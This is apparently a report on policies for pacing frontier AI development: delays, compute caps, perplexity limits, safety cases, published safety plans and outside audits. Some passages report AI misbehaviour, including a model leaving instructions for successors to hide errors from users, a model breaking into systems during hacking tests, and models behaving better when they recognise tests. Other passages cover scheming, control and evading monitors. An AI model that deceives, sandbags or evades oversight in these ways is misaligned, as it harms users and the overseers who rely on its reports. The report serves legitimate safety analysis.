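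Amodei calls the six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Mynavi News reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay. A run that starts in January can use methods that weren't ready in November, so Anthropic should recover much of the lost time.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. On October 26, Anthropic had already told investors, in the list of risks in its prospectus, that it had postponed pretraining "for more than a month". It still released new models in September and November. Tech Trenches nevertheless believes that the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

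The delay did not visibly hurt Anthropic's share price, which rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Some of that rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock that day.

### How much time these measures would buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of each measure with a simulation called the AI Futures Model, which represents how better AI speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better AI. The group compares when AI would reach certain milestones with and without each measure. One milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work. A later one is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work.

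| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days, for "dangerous capabilities" in general | No separate estimate |

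Lifland thinks the figure for the training delay is slightly too low. The figures for the 60-to-90-day wait may be too high, because they are based on a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Congress is unlikely to act that fast, and Amodei's version would exempt small improvements. The delays to the later milestone are longer because the company loses time with each generation of models, and probably because later models would have sped up research more.

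Lifland stresses that these are medians of wide distributions. Naam disputes the forecasts behind them in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the AI Futures Project and others badly overestimate what AI can do in messy real work. Naam cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the group's earlier *AI 2027* scenario implied. If Naam is right, AI will reach both milestones later, and waiting periods will gain less time because each new model adds less to research.

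METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up is evidence on the other side, though METR was unsure how large the speed-up is. The table is therefore more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates. Even if its estimates have wide errors, a wait of 60 to 90 days should gain far more time than postponing one training run.

These delays are all short compared with the time safety research may need. In the earlier worked example, a two-month delay would lower the chance of reaching AGI unprepared by a little over two percentage points, and a two-week delay would lower it by about half a point.

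### Caps on research compute

A research compute cap limits how much computing power a company may use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose one in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15% of a company's compute, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They expect that this would not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

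With less compute, researchers run fewer experiments and train smaller models. In one of Larsen and Dean's illustrations, a company cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20% and raises customers' share from 19% to 51%. If the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, as Gan assumes, the company would slow to about 55% of its former pace, and progress that used to take a year would take about 22 months.

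That calculation leaves out growth in the company's total compute. A cap set as a percentage of the total allows more compute as the company buys chips. After two doublings, 15% of the new total equals 60% of the old one. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests fixed limits that avoid this problem, such as 10% of what the company was spending on compute at the end of 2026.

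Enforcing a cap requires knowing what every chip is doing. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) would have each company log every computing job, including who ran it, on which chips and with what data. The company would sort the jobs into two categories, capability work and everything else, counting mixed work as capability work. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second category. An independent auditor would check the figures.

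Dean and Larsen don't think this basic method would withstand the pressure of a real slowdown. They worry most about companies using outside compute and mislabeling capability research, both of which can happen without anyone deciding to lie. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means 6% of all compute, a company under a 15% cap could be using 21%, or 40% more than the rule allows. A company could also generate training data before the cap takes effect.

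Even an honest company might find ways to progress with few chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Barnett doubts that compute caps alone would slow such innovation enough, but also found that the compute used to develop the more resource-intensive improvements doubled every year. If that continues, a fixed cap will block more of them over time.

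Companies might not resist caps as strongly as other limits, because chips taken from research can immediately earn money from customers. The drawback is that better products arrive later. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested moving more of Meta's compute from research to serving users. Leicht thinks limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they also seem fairly easy to game.

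Caps and waiting periods slow development at different times. A cap slows it immediately, and most of the delay comes while models are still relatively weak. A waiting period allows faster progress at first and slows it more later, when models are more dangerous. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean rate caps as equally good or slightly better. They would prefer both, but they consider the choice close enough to push for whichever is more feasible.

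### Ceilings measured by perplexity

A company that finds better methods can make a stronger model with the same chips, so some proposals limit capability directly. In November, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed measuring capability partly by perplexity.

Language models predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next token on average, and lower is better. Let p₁ to pₙ be the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then:

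log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens in a short phrase probabilities of 50%, 20% and 40%. Its log-perplexity is 1.07. A better model gives them 60%, 40% and 50%, for a log-perplexity of 0.71. Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity, or about 2.9 for the first model and 2.0 for the second. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

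In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's newest models are below 0.8. Pachocki favors this measure because models soon outgrow ordinary benchmarks, while progress in pretraining should remain informative. Important abilities have appeared as log-perplexity fell, but nobody could predict which ones would appear at which level. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, one model began producing groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be. A rapid series of advances in pretraining could follow "as soon as 2027".

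Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would stop at a common limit until they could monitor AI well enough to pass it, however long that research took. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Developers would then agree on the next limit. On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a broader version, with evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

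Anthropic's Kaplan replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and called pretraining loss, another name for log-perplexity, an excellent research tool. But Kaplan thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it misses reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

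| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a perplexity limit would have missed nearly all of the company's progress in that time. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so the measure is more relevant now than it would have been in 2025.

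Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the number. Changing how they divide text into tokens would be enough. If a model's total loss on a passage is 100, dividing the passage into 125 tokens gives a loss of 0.80 per token, while dividing it into 110 gives 0.91, which makes a current model look like GPT-4. Regulators could prevent this by measuring loss per character on a common text, but a developer could still get a worse score by leaving similar text out of its training data.

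Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach models to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated tests, misalignment scores fell as its pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. As Kaplan admits, larger models are also better at noticing tests, so they may have behaved better only because they knew they were being tested.

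Kaplan would instead combine several measures: capability benchmarks run after all of a model's training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitors, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, embedded evaluators, and a waiting period before developers use new models to build successors. This combination would be harder to game than a single number, but developers would have more to agree on. Kaplan accepts part of Pachocki's worry about monitoring, since stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

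### Safety thresholds or compute caps

Amodei would also let the government block the training or use of models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Under a similar approach, which the AI Futures Project calls safety-case-based pacing, a developer stops if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Hubinger would also rather block a company's internal use of risky models than move its compute.

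The AI Futures Project made a strong case for a safety threshold in August. A constant compute cap slows safe and dangerous work alike, and much of the delay comes early, whereas a safety threshold slows development when the danger is greatest. Extra time is also more useful then, because stronger models can help with alignment research. A threshold also encourages precautions other than delay. If a company catches a model trying to pass on its own aims to its successor, it should withdraw the model and fix the problem, but a compute cap does nothing to encourage this. A safety threshold also gives companies a reason to choose designs whose reasoning people can read, even if they cost more to run.

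Westover, writing for the same group in November, argues that this is the wrong method for now. Westover compares it to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes are weaker than expected. Westover also argues that even a device that identified every harmful deployment would be a bad basis for pacing, because thieves could steal a company's methods and build a dangerous model that the company had declined to deploy. This objection applies less to Amodei's version, which covers training as well as use and requires better security.

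A company's promise to stop later is less credible than a slowdown now, because rivals and foreign governments can see what the company is giving up. A sudden stop near the threshold could also leave them too little time to negotiate. A rule that penalizes companies when their models appear dangerous could discourage them from releasing models or testing them on tasks where the models might misbehave, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

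Westover's most serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgments while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects that dangerous development would continue with official approval, and that regulators could favor one company over another without anyone being able to prove it. A compute cap, by contrast, treats every company alike. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but has a similar worry about them, because he does not know how to make them hard to game.

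The limit's effectiveness would depend heavily on the auditors' risk estimates. If three companies each operated at the AI Futures Project's example limit of about 1% a month, they would have a combined 42% chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover within a year and a half. At 2% a month, the chance would be 66%. Auditors have no record of past takeovers to help them tell 1% from 2%.

Westover also warns that safety cases might stop development for too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first. This partly conflicts with the prediction that auditors will approve too much, although some regulators could be too strict and others too lenient.

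The two sides agree more on the final goal than on what to do first. In August, the AI Futures Project itself preferred a limit on risk in the long term, and Westover would start with a compute cap or a six-month waiting period while people develop a science of risk assessment. Leicht would also combine input limits, safety requirements and speed limits in sequence. Starting with a cap or a waiting period makes sense as long as developers regard rigorous safety cases as an aspiration, because either measure can provide time before anyone knows how to make such a case.

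### The cost to the American lead

Amodei argues that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy, so they would probably slow down too.

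By these estimates, the United States could keep its lead through a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The longest median delay in the table is five months, which is shorter than China's present gap, so the United States would stay ahead even if Chinese developers did not slow down at all. A 15% compute cap would cause a year's delay, which is longer than that gap, so the United States would keep its lead only if China lost most of what it now gains by following. ChinaTalk expects that restrictions of this kind would use up much of the lead, but not all of it.

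*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) is more optimistic because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI does more of the research, having more compute becomes more like having more researchers, and the United States could use its compute to speed up again if China came close. The advantage could shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips and American companies did not.

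Better estimates of the US lead may not settle whether to slow down. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that people in Washington told Qian they would be more comfortable slowing down if the United States were further ahead. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

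## What a published plan would have to contain

A developer could adopt every measure described so far without explaining why it expects them to be enough. An end-to-end plan would explain this. It is a published account of how a developer intends to get safely from today's models to superintelligence, including what it will do if a step fails.

A safety framework only has to cover the next threshold. OpenAI's framework, for example, commits the company to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a matching standard. This implies that OpenAI hasn't finished working out those safeguards, and the commitment doesn't require it to explain how or when it will. A plan would have to give reasons to expect date L to come before date T, whereas a framework can require this without giving any.

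Developers sometimes treat a safety framework as if it were a plan. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had a plan for keeping the AGI they were trying to build controllable, safe and beneficial, and four said yes. Anthropic and Meta each pointed to a framework, OpenAI pointed to a page of safety principles, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said its plan was internal.

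### Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, tried to sketch the best possible plan for an imagined AI company in *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025). The company fully believes it will build AGI by 2027, and it will carry out the plan it is given if doing so delays it by no more than three months.

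Hobbhahn's median forecast was that AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027, and that companies would have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers a year later. The forecast has held up well so far. Hobbhahn expected AI to handle eight-hour machine-learning tasks in 2026, and by that spring Anthropic reported that AI could handle tasks of about 12 hours, although the two measures differ. Hobbhahn thinks people who expect slower progress should still want a plan if they consider this scenario even 10% likely.

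The other assumptions are deliberately pessimistic:

- No company is willing to stop racing.
- Alignment research produces no breakthrough, so developers have to rely on improved versions of existing tools.
- Governments sign no major treaty and pass no major new laws.
- AGI is a language model with extra tools and a great deal of reinforcement learning, and people may no longer be able to read or trust its written reasoning.

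The assumption about racing now looks slightly too pessimistic, because OpenAI has twice halted training and Anthropic has postponed a run. But both companies have stayed roughly within the three-month limit that Hobbhahn's imaginary company set.

Hobbhahn thought catastrophe was the default outcome unless a developer met two conditions. First, by the time AI can replace a top researcher, the developer must protect its model weights to at least the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Otherwise someone could steal the model, or the model could copy itself elsewhere, and the developer's other precautions would not apply to the copy. Second, the developer must ensure that the first AI to speed up research greatly, perhaps tenfold, is not successfully scheming, which means pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. The developer would still meet this condition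 if the AI schemed but the developer detected it or could stop its schemes from working.

Most of Hobbhahn's urgent measures serve the second condition. Developers would keep models reasoning in text that people can read, even if this made ordinary uses cost twice as much and high-stakes uses five times as much. They would rely mainly on monitoring this text closely as long as it is readable and reflects the model's actual reasoning, and on *control* if it stops being so. Control means assuming that the model is scheming and arranging its work so that it can't do serious harm. Developers would also study when and why models scheme, for example by searching 100 million real responses for signs of scheming.

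For the first condition, a company's security staff would get each new model about three months before the public, so they could use it to strengthen the company's defenses. Anthropic later gave its partners similar early access to its Mythos-class models.

Interpretability and other fundamental research have lower priority, because a developer with two or three years can't count on that research succeeding. Hobbhahn also wanted a safety-first culture, but thought the right kind probably existed only in militaries, if anywhere. At a minimum, a company's leaders should agree on what evidence would make them pause, and they should look for that evidence.

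Hobbhahn admitted that the plan has serious weaknesses. It has no safety budget and no stated level of acceptable risk. It may also be inconsistent, since a company that refuses a longer delay might also refuse to make the sacrifices needed to keep its models' reasoning readable. And it combines precautions without evidence that they fail in different cases. Suppose that three monitors each miss 10% of sabotage attempts. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one attempt in 1,000, but if they all miss the same attempts, 10% will still get through, just as with a single monitor.

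One reader replied that the plan leaves out governments, and wanted proposals ready in case officials suddenly became concerned. The reader also wanted a decision in advance about what the trailing companies should do if one company's lead became insurmountable. OpenAI's old promise to assist a rival close to AGI was one answer to this.

Hobbhahn knew the sketch was inadequate and hoped the companies had better plans. In the post, he therefore asked them to publish those plans, without secret information, so that governments, academics and civil society could criticize and improve them.

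### The contents of a plan

Hobbhahn's post and the Future of Life Institute's criteria for a good strategy together suggest six parts:

1. A forecast, with dates and probabilities for the abilities that matter most, such as replacing the company's own top researchers.
2. The safety problems that the developer must solve before each stage, and the risk it would accept in going ahead.
3. A method for each problem, with a budget and a person who is responsible for it.
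4. Tests that could show that a method is failing, and a procedure for handling serious warning signs.
5. A fallback for problems that are still unsolved when the next stage arrives, including the conditions for stopping.
6. An endpoint, which covers who would govern superintelligence, how the developer would prevent insiders from using it to seize political power, and what would happen to people whose work it takes over.

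Former staff and later critics would also want the plan to compare the company's course with the alternatives. Coxon's demand for "extraordinary confidence" that no better trajectory exists implies that a company should explain which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. But Soares argues that a company doing so must also do everything in its power to change the circumstances that seem to force it to. Its plan would then need a section on ending the race, with the same kinds of methods and tests as the technical sections.

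An entry for a single stage might look like this, with invented details:

*By June 2027 we expect to have a model that can do a month of research without help. Before we use it for research, our monitors must catch 99% of the sabotage attempts that an outside team stages. The head of monitoring is responsible and has 60 staff and 5% of our research compute. If the monitors catch less than 90% in March, we will conclude that the method is failing and prepare to have people approve every important action. If neither approach works by June, we will not use the model.*

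An outsider could dispute almost every number in this entry, but could not object as specifically to a general promise to monitor models carefully. A critic might argue, for example, that 99% is too low, or that a result of 90% in March would leave too little time to prepare the alternative.

### Google DeepMind's paper from forecast to endpoint

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind's safety researchers published in April 2025, may still be the most complete technical document from a leading developer. The table shows what it covers at each step of a plan, using the Future of Life Institute's summary and the company's later safety framework.

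| Step | What Google DeepMind has published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | AI at the level of the top 1 percent of skilled adults is plausible by 2030 | A probability for that date or any other |
| Problems | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks | Technical approaches to mistakes and structural risks |
| Methods | For misalignment, safer models and secure systems around them | Deadlines and people responsible |
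| Tests | Safety cases for decisions about deployment | A numerical limit on the chance of failure |
| Fallback | No outside release if the remaining risk is unacceptable | A commitment to stop development |
| Endpoint | Safety measures for AGI | A route from AGI to superintelligence, and what follows |

The researchers divide safety cases into inability cases, which are arguments that a model lacks the skills to cause the harm, and control cases, which are arguments that the safeguards would catch it. By the time AGI arrives, the developer will depend mostly on control cases. Those require a realistic test of whether a very capable model could evade its safeguards, and such a test is difficult to run if the model recognizes it.

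The fallback has weakened since the paper appeared, because the company's framework no longer mentions pausing development. The framework also refers to several councils and an "appropriate governance function" but gives no single body final authority.

The missing endpoint matters most if superintelligence follows AGI quickly. Hobbhahn forecasts that AI with superhuman general abilities will have spread through every part of society three years after AI first replaces a top researcher. On that timeline, a developer that had solved every problem in the paper would have about three years to plan for much more powerful AI.

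The researchers aren't to blame for some of these gaps, because they were writing a technical research agenda, not a company strategy. But by June 2026, the institute had found no explicit strategy from the company's leaders for keeping AGI aligned or under control.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published since

Anthropic has published parts of a plan in several places. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap is the most concrete, because it sets goals with target dates. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The method had to match what hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty program could find together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a target date of January 1, 2027, the company's "moderate confidence" of success, and completion on October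 6.

This goal has a method, a deadline, a test and an estimate of success, which is most of what a plan needs for one problem. But it is about preventing people from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. A company could meet many goals of this kind and still have no way to align a superintelligence.

*Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes another goal that is closer to the main problem. Anthropic intends to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027. The company thinks policies against releasing dangerous models may also need to address the speed of research. Mathur reports that Anthropic now also assesses whether major new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training.

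Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes something like an endpoint, defining success by five outcomes. One is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", and the others concern law, democracy, prosperity and the sharing of AI's benefits. Anthropic would still have to show how the roadmap's goals lead to these outcomes.

Recent essays by Amodei, the chief executive, don't close that gap. In September he proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, joint control of the pace of AI development by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China. In November he added principles for legislation. Most of this concerns what governments should require, and the Future of Life Institute excludes such advice when it assesses a company's own strategy.

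In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to assume good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, and that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. The two disagree about whether the same approach will work for much stronger systems, and a plan would have to give evidence that it will.

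Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes an optimistic, an intermediate and a pessimistic future, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be. If Anthropic said which it now expects, and what evidence would change its mind, outsiders could judge whether its current work suits that future. In 2025 Amodei also set a goal of being able to "reliably detect most model problems" through interpretability by 2027. That date is now close enough for Anthropic to report whether it is on track.

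OpenAI's newest statements set out a clearer order of events than the page of principles it gave to the institute. That page includes "defense in depth" and "human control", which would fit almost any sequence of decisions. OpenAI has since introduced its stage-by-stage safety reviews, and Pachocki has proposed common limits on capability.

Pachocki's proposal is the closest either company has come to a fallback, because developers would wait at each limit until they could monitor AI well enough to go past it. But it depends on rivals agreeing to the same limits. OpenAI would also need to explain how it expects to develop better monitors before March 2028, when it hopes to have an automated AI researcher, and what it would do if they weren't ready by then.

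### How the AI Safety Index grades these strategies

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3 from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then each gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

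The grade for existential safety combines four indicators: the company's strategy, how it monitors models used by its own staff, how much technical safety research it publishes, and how much it supports outside researchers. According to the instructions, a good strategy would be detailed and "highly likely" to solve alignment and control very soon. It would also include a way to detect misaligned models, criteria for halting, protection against hackers, and a description of how the company or society would govern AGI.

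An A requires a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards. A C is for a basic strategy with few technical or measurable safeguards, a D is for vague or incomplete plans, and an F is for no credible strategy. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, and Google DeepMind received a D. Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F.

The highest grade in the index's grade table is D+. The summary's wording, "no company exceeds C-", is less precise and could give the impression that the best company got a C-.

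Even that may overstate the quality of the plans, because the reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the top three companies, which scored above the others only because of their research and their support for outsiders. The Future of Life Institute counted 46 relevant publications from Anthropic since 2023, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI, but it found no company that had published a quantitative bound on the chance that alignment or control would fail. David Krueger, one of the reviewers, called the lack of progress toward credible plans "scandalous" in a comment the institute published with the results.

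The grades are limited evidence. Reviewers mostly see what companies choose to disclose, so they can't always distinguish a missing plan from a secret one. Z.ai, for instance, failed even though it says it has an internal strategy. Each reviewer also chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether reviewers agreed on a D+ or gave very different grades that averaged to one. A more generous reviewer could plausibly have given Google DeepMind a C for its 2025 paper, since the paper contains real technical detail.

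The reviewers' standards are open to dispute too. One thought interpretability was inadequate as a main strategy because "detection is not prevention". Reviewers were also skeptical about monitoring a model's written reasoning, which Hobbhahn would make the main defense as long as the reasoning stays readable. A company that adopted Hobbhahn's plan in full might still get a poor grade from someone who distrusts a model's written reasoning.

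The evidence also predates OpenAI's stage reviews and both companies' recent proposals on pace. These might raise a grade slightly, but the reviewers' main finding agrees with Hubinger's admission in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

### Having AI do the alignment research

The most common answer to the missing steps is that AI will help to fill them in. OpenAI wants its AI researcher to make progress on alignment as well as on capabilities, and it told the institute that one of its safety projects is automating alignment. Hobbhahn's plan also depends on this approach, which works roughly as follows:

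1. The developer builds AI about as good as its best human researchers and checks that the AI isn't scheming, or contains it well enough that scheming would fail.
2. It runs many copies on alignment, control and security research, and people check the results.
3. It uses the results to build a somewhat stronger model that it can also trust or contain.
4. The stronger model takes over the research, and the cycle continues toward superintelligence.

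Hobbhahn hoped that the first such AI could compress 100 years of human safety research into less than a year. This makes the approach attractive to people with short timelines, because the extra research capacity would arrive just when the problem became urgent. People could prepare by working out the concepts and writing perhaps 100 project proposals for the AI to carry out. Defenders can also argue that AI too weak to do good alignment research may be too weak to take over the world. That argument is less reassuring about particular dangers, since a model could become very good at hacking before it was good at alignment research.

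Claude led none of Anthropic's research and development in February 2026 and 26% of it by August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026). "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. But by Anthropic's conservative count, only about 12% of the compute for AI-run research went to safety in July, so automation may currently be bringing dangerous AI closer faster than it improves the safeguards.

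Critics call the approach circular, because the developer would have to trust AI to discover how to make AI trustworthy. But the first AI doesn't need to be as trustworthy as a superintelligence would. It only has to be safe enough to help with the next model, which can then help with the one after that. The approach is therefore not strictly circular, but its success depends on the first model and on every handover after it. If each handover had a 95% chance of going well, the chance of ten going well in a row would be about 60%.

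Checking an AI's research may be harder than preventing sabotage. Even a model with no secret aims could produce convincing but wrong research if its training rewarded being convincing. Meeting Hobbhahn's condition that the AI isn't scheming successfully would not prevent this.

The developer also needs time to use the AI. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behavior that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead to do alignment research. CA23 says in the strategy's favor that very few other routes to lasting safety are fully worked out, but expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month.

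The value of a short lead depends on how much AI speeds up the research. One month would produce ten months of ordinary progress with a tenfold speed-up, and a little over eight years with a hundredfold speed-up, which is about what Hobbhahn's hope implies. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years even with AI's help, so a developer relying on a one-month lead needs to expect a speed-up close to a hundredfold.

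Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, doubts that any such explosion in research is near. He told Mint, in *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*, that AI agents won't be much better than people and that the bottlenecks will take years to solve. If he is right, developers would get less help with alignment but have longer to do it themselves. This approach would fare worst if AI sped up capability research a great deal and alignment research only a little. That could easily happen, because benchmarks can score improvements in capability automatically.

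A developer that relies on automated alignment research can still publish a meaningful plan. The plan would state what evidence would justify trusting the first automated researchers, how much of their work would go to safety, and how long the developer expects its lead to last. It would also need a rule for handling results that nobody can check. CA23 had to infer Anthropic's strategy from the company's conduct, and Anthropic could confirm or correct that inference by publishing the strategy itself.

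### Objections to publishing plans

Z.ai told the institute that it keeps its plan internal because the field is changing quickly and the solutions are still very uncertain. Detailed plans do go out of date. In December 2025, eight months after Google DeepMind's safety paper, the company's interpretability team gave up its goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks and turned to more practical methods. But the team published its reasons, so other researchers could learn from the change.

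A rule requiring developers to publish and justify material changes to their plans would let them change their minds while making it harder to abandon a difficult goal quietly. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year, and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Anthropic also keeps an archive of roadmap goals that it has completed or significantly changed.

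The need for secrecy is a better reason to withhold some details. A full description of a company's security could help thieves, and a model trained on a description of the company's monitors could use it to evade them. Publishing some safety methods would also help competitors build stronger models.

Hobbhahn would deal with this by preparing different versions of the plan for different readers. Everyone who makes important decisions inside the company would get the full plan, including how much risk its leaders are willing to take. Outside experts would get it under confidentiality agreements, and the public would get as much detail as possible. Anthropic's policy already promises all full-time employees an unredacted version of its roadmap. Most of what outsiders need, such as the forecast, the accepted risk and the conditions for stopping, would reveal little about how to build a model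 and is more likely to embarrass a company than to help its rivals.

A published plan could also make people feel safer than they should. A company could improve its grade in the institute's index by writing a better document without making its models any safer. A long plan full of dates might reassure investors and officials even if its central method had little chance of working.

A company can reduce this danger by publishing its estimate of the chance that each step, and the plan as a whole, will succeed. A plan with a 60% chance of success would be hard to present as reassurance. The company would be tempted to exaggerate, but outsiders could compare its estimates with its results. For example, Anthropic had moderate confidence in its jailbreak-finding goal and reported reaching it almost three months early. One success is weak evidence that its estimates are reliable, particularly since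 Anthropic judged the result itself. After 20 or 30 such goals, outsiders could see whether Anthropic usually achieves what it is moderately confident about, and how much to trust its estimates for goals that nobody can test before superintelligence arrives.

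## Outside verification of readiness claims

Most of the evidence that a developer is ready for more powerful AI comes from the developer itself, which stands to earn money if it is judged ready. Brundage, OpenAI's former adviser on AGI readiness, has since founded an institute on the idea that AI companies shouldn't evaluate themselves (Fortune, 2026).

An outsider who wanted to check a claim of readiness would have to examine five things:

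- the model, including abilities it might hide and aims its developer didn't intend
- the training process, which may reward a model for cheating or for concealing mistakes
- the safeguards in use, as they work on an ordinary day and not only as company documents describe them
- the resources that actually go to safety work
- the pace of research, which determines how soon the company will have a model that today's safeguards can't handle

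Tests of a finished model can show how it behaves but are less useful for showing how training produced that behavior. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. Someone who tested only the finished model might notice the concealment but would have trouble finding out what in its training had caused it.

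The pace of research is also hard to judge from outside. Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Unreleased models' scores rule that out. The figure of 6% of research compute going to safety is Anthropic's own estimate, based on its own labels.

Preparing for an outside review can expose a problem before the reviewer sees anything. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet and disclosed three break-ins. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts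 and found no other case as severe.

### From access to consequences

An outside assessment has six steps:

1. **Access.** The company and the evaluator agree on what the evaluator may see, for how long, and which employees it may talk to.
2. **Evidence.** The evaluator collects documents, data and interviews, and runs its own tests if it can.
3. **Judgement.** It decides whether the evidence supports the company's claim, and how confident it is.
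4. **Redaction.** The company removes information that it considers too sensitive to publish.
5. **Publication.** The evaluator releases its findings, with or without the company's approval.
6. **Consequence.** Someone changes a plan because of the findings, or nobody does.

A failure at any step can make the others useless. A company could give an evaluator every document it has and then block the report, or let the evaluator publish a damning report and then change nothing.

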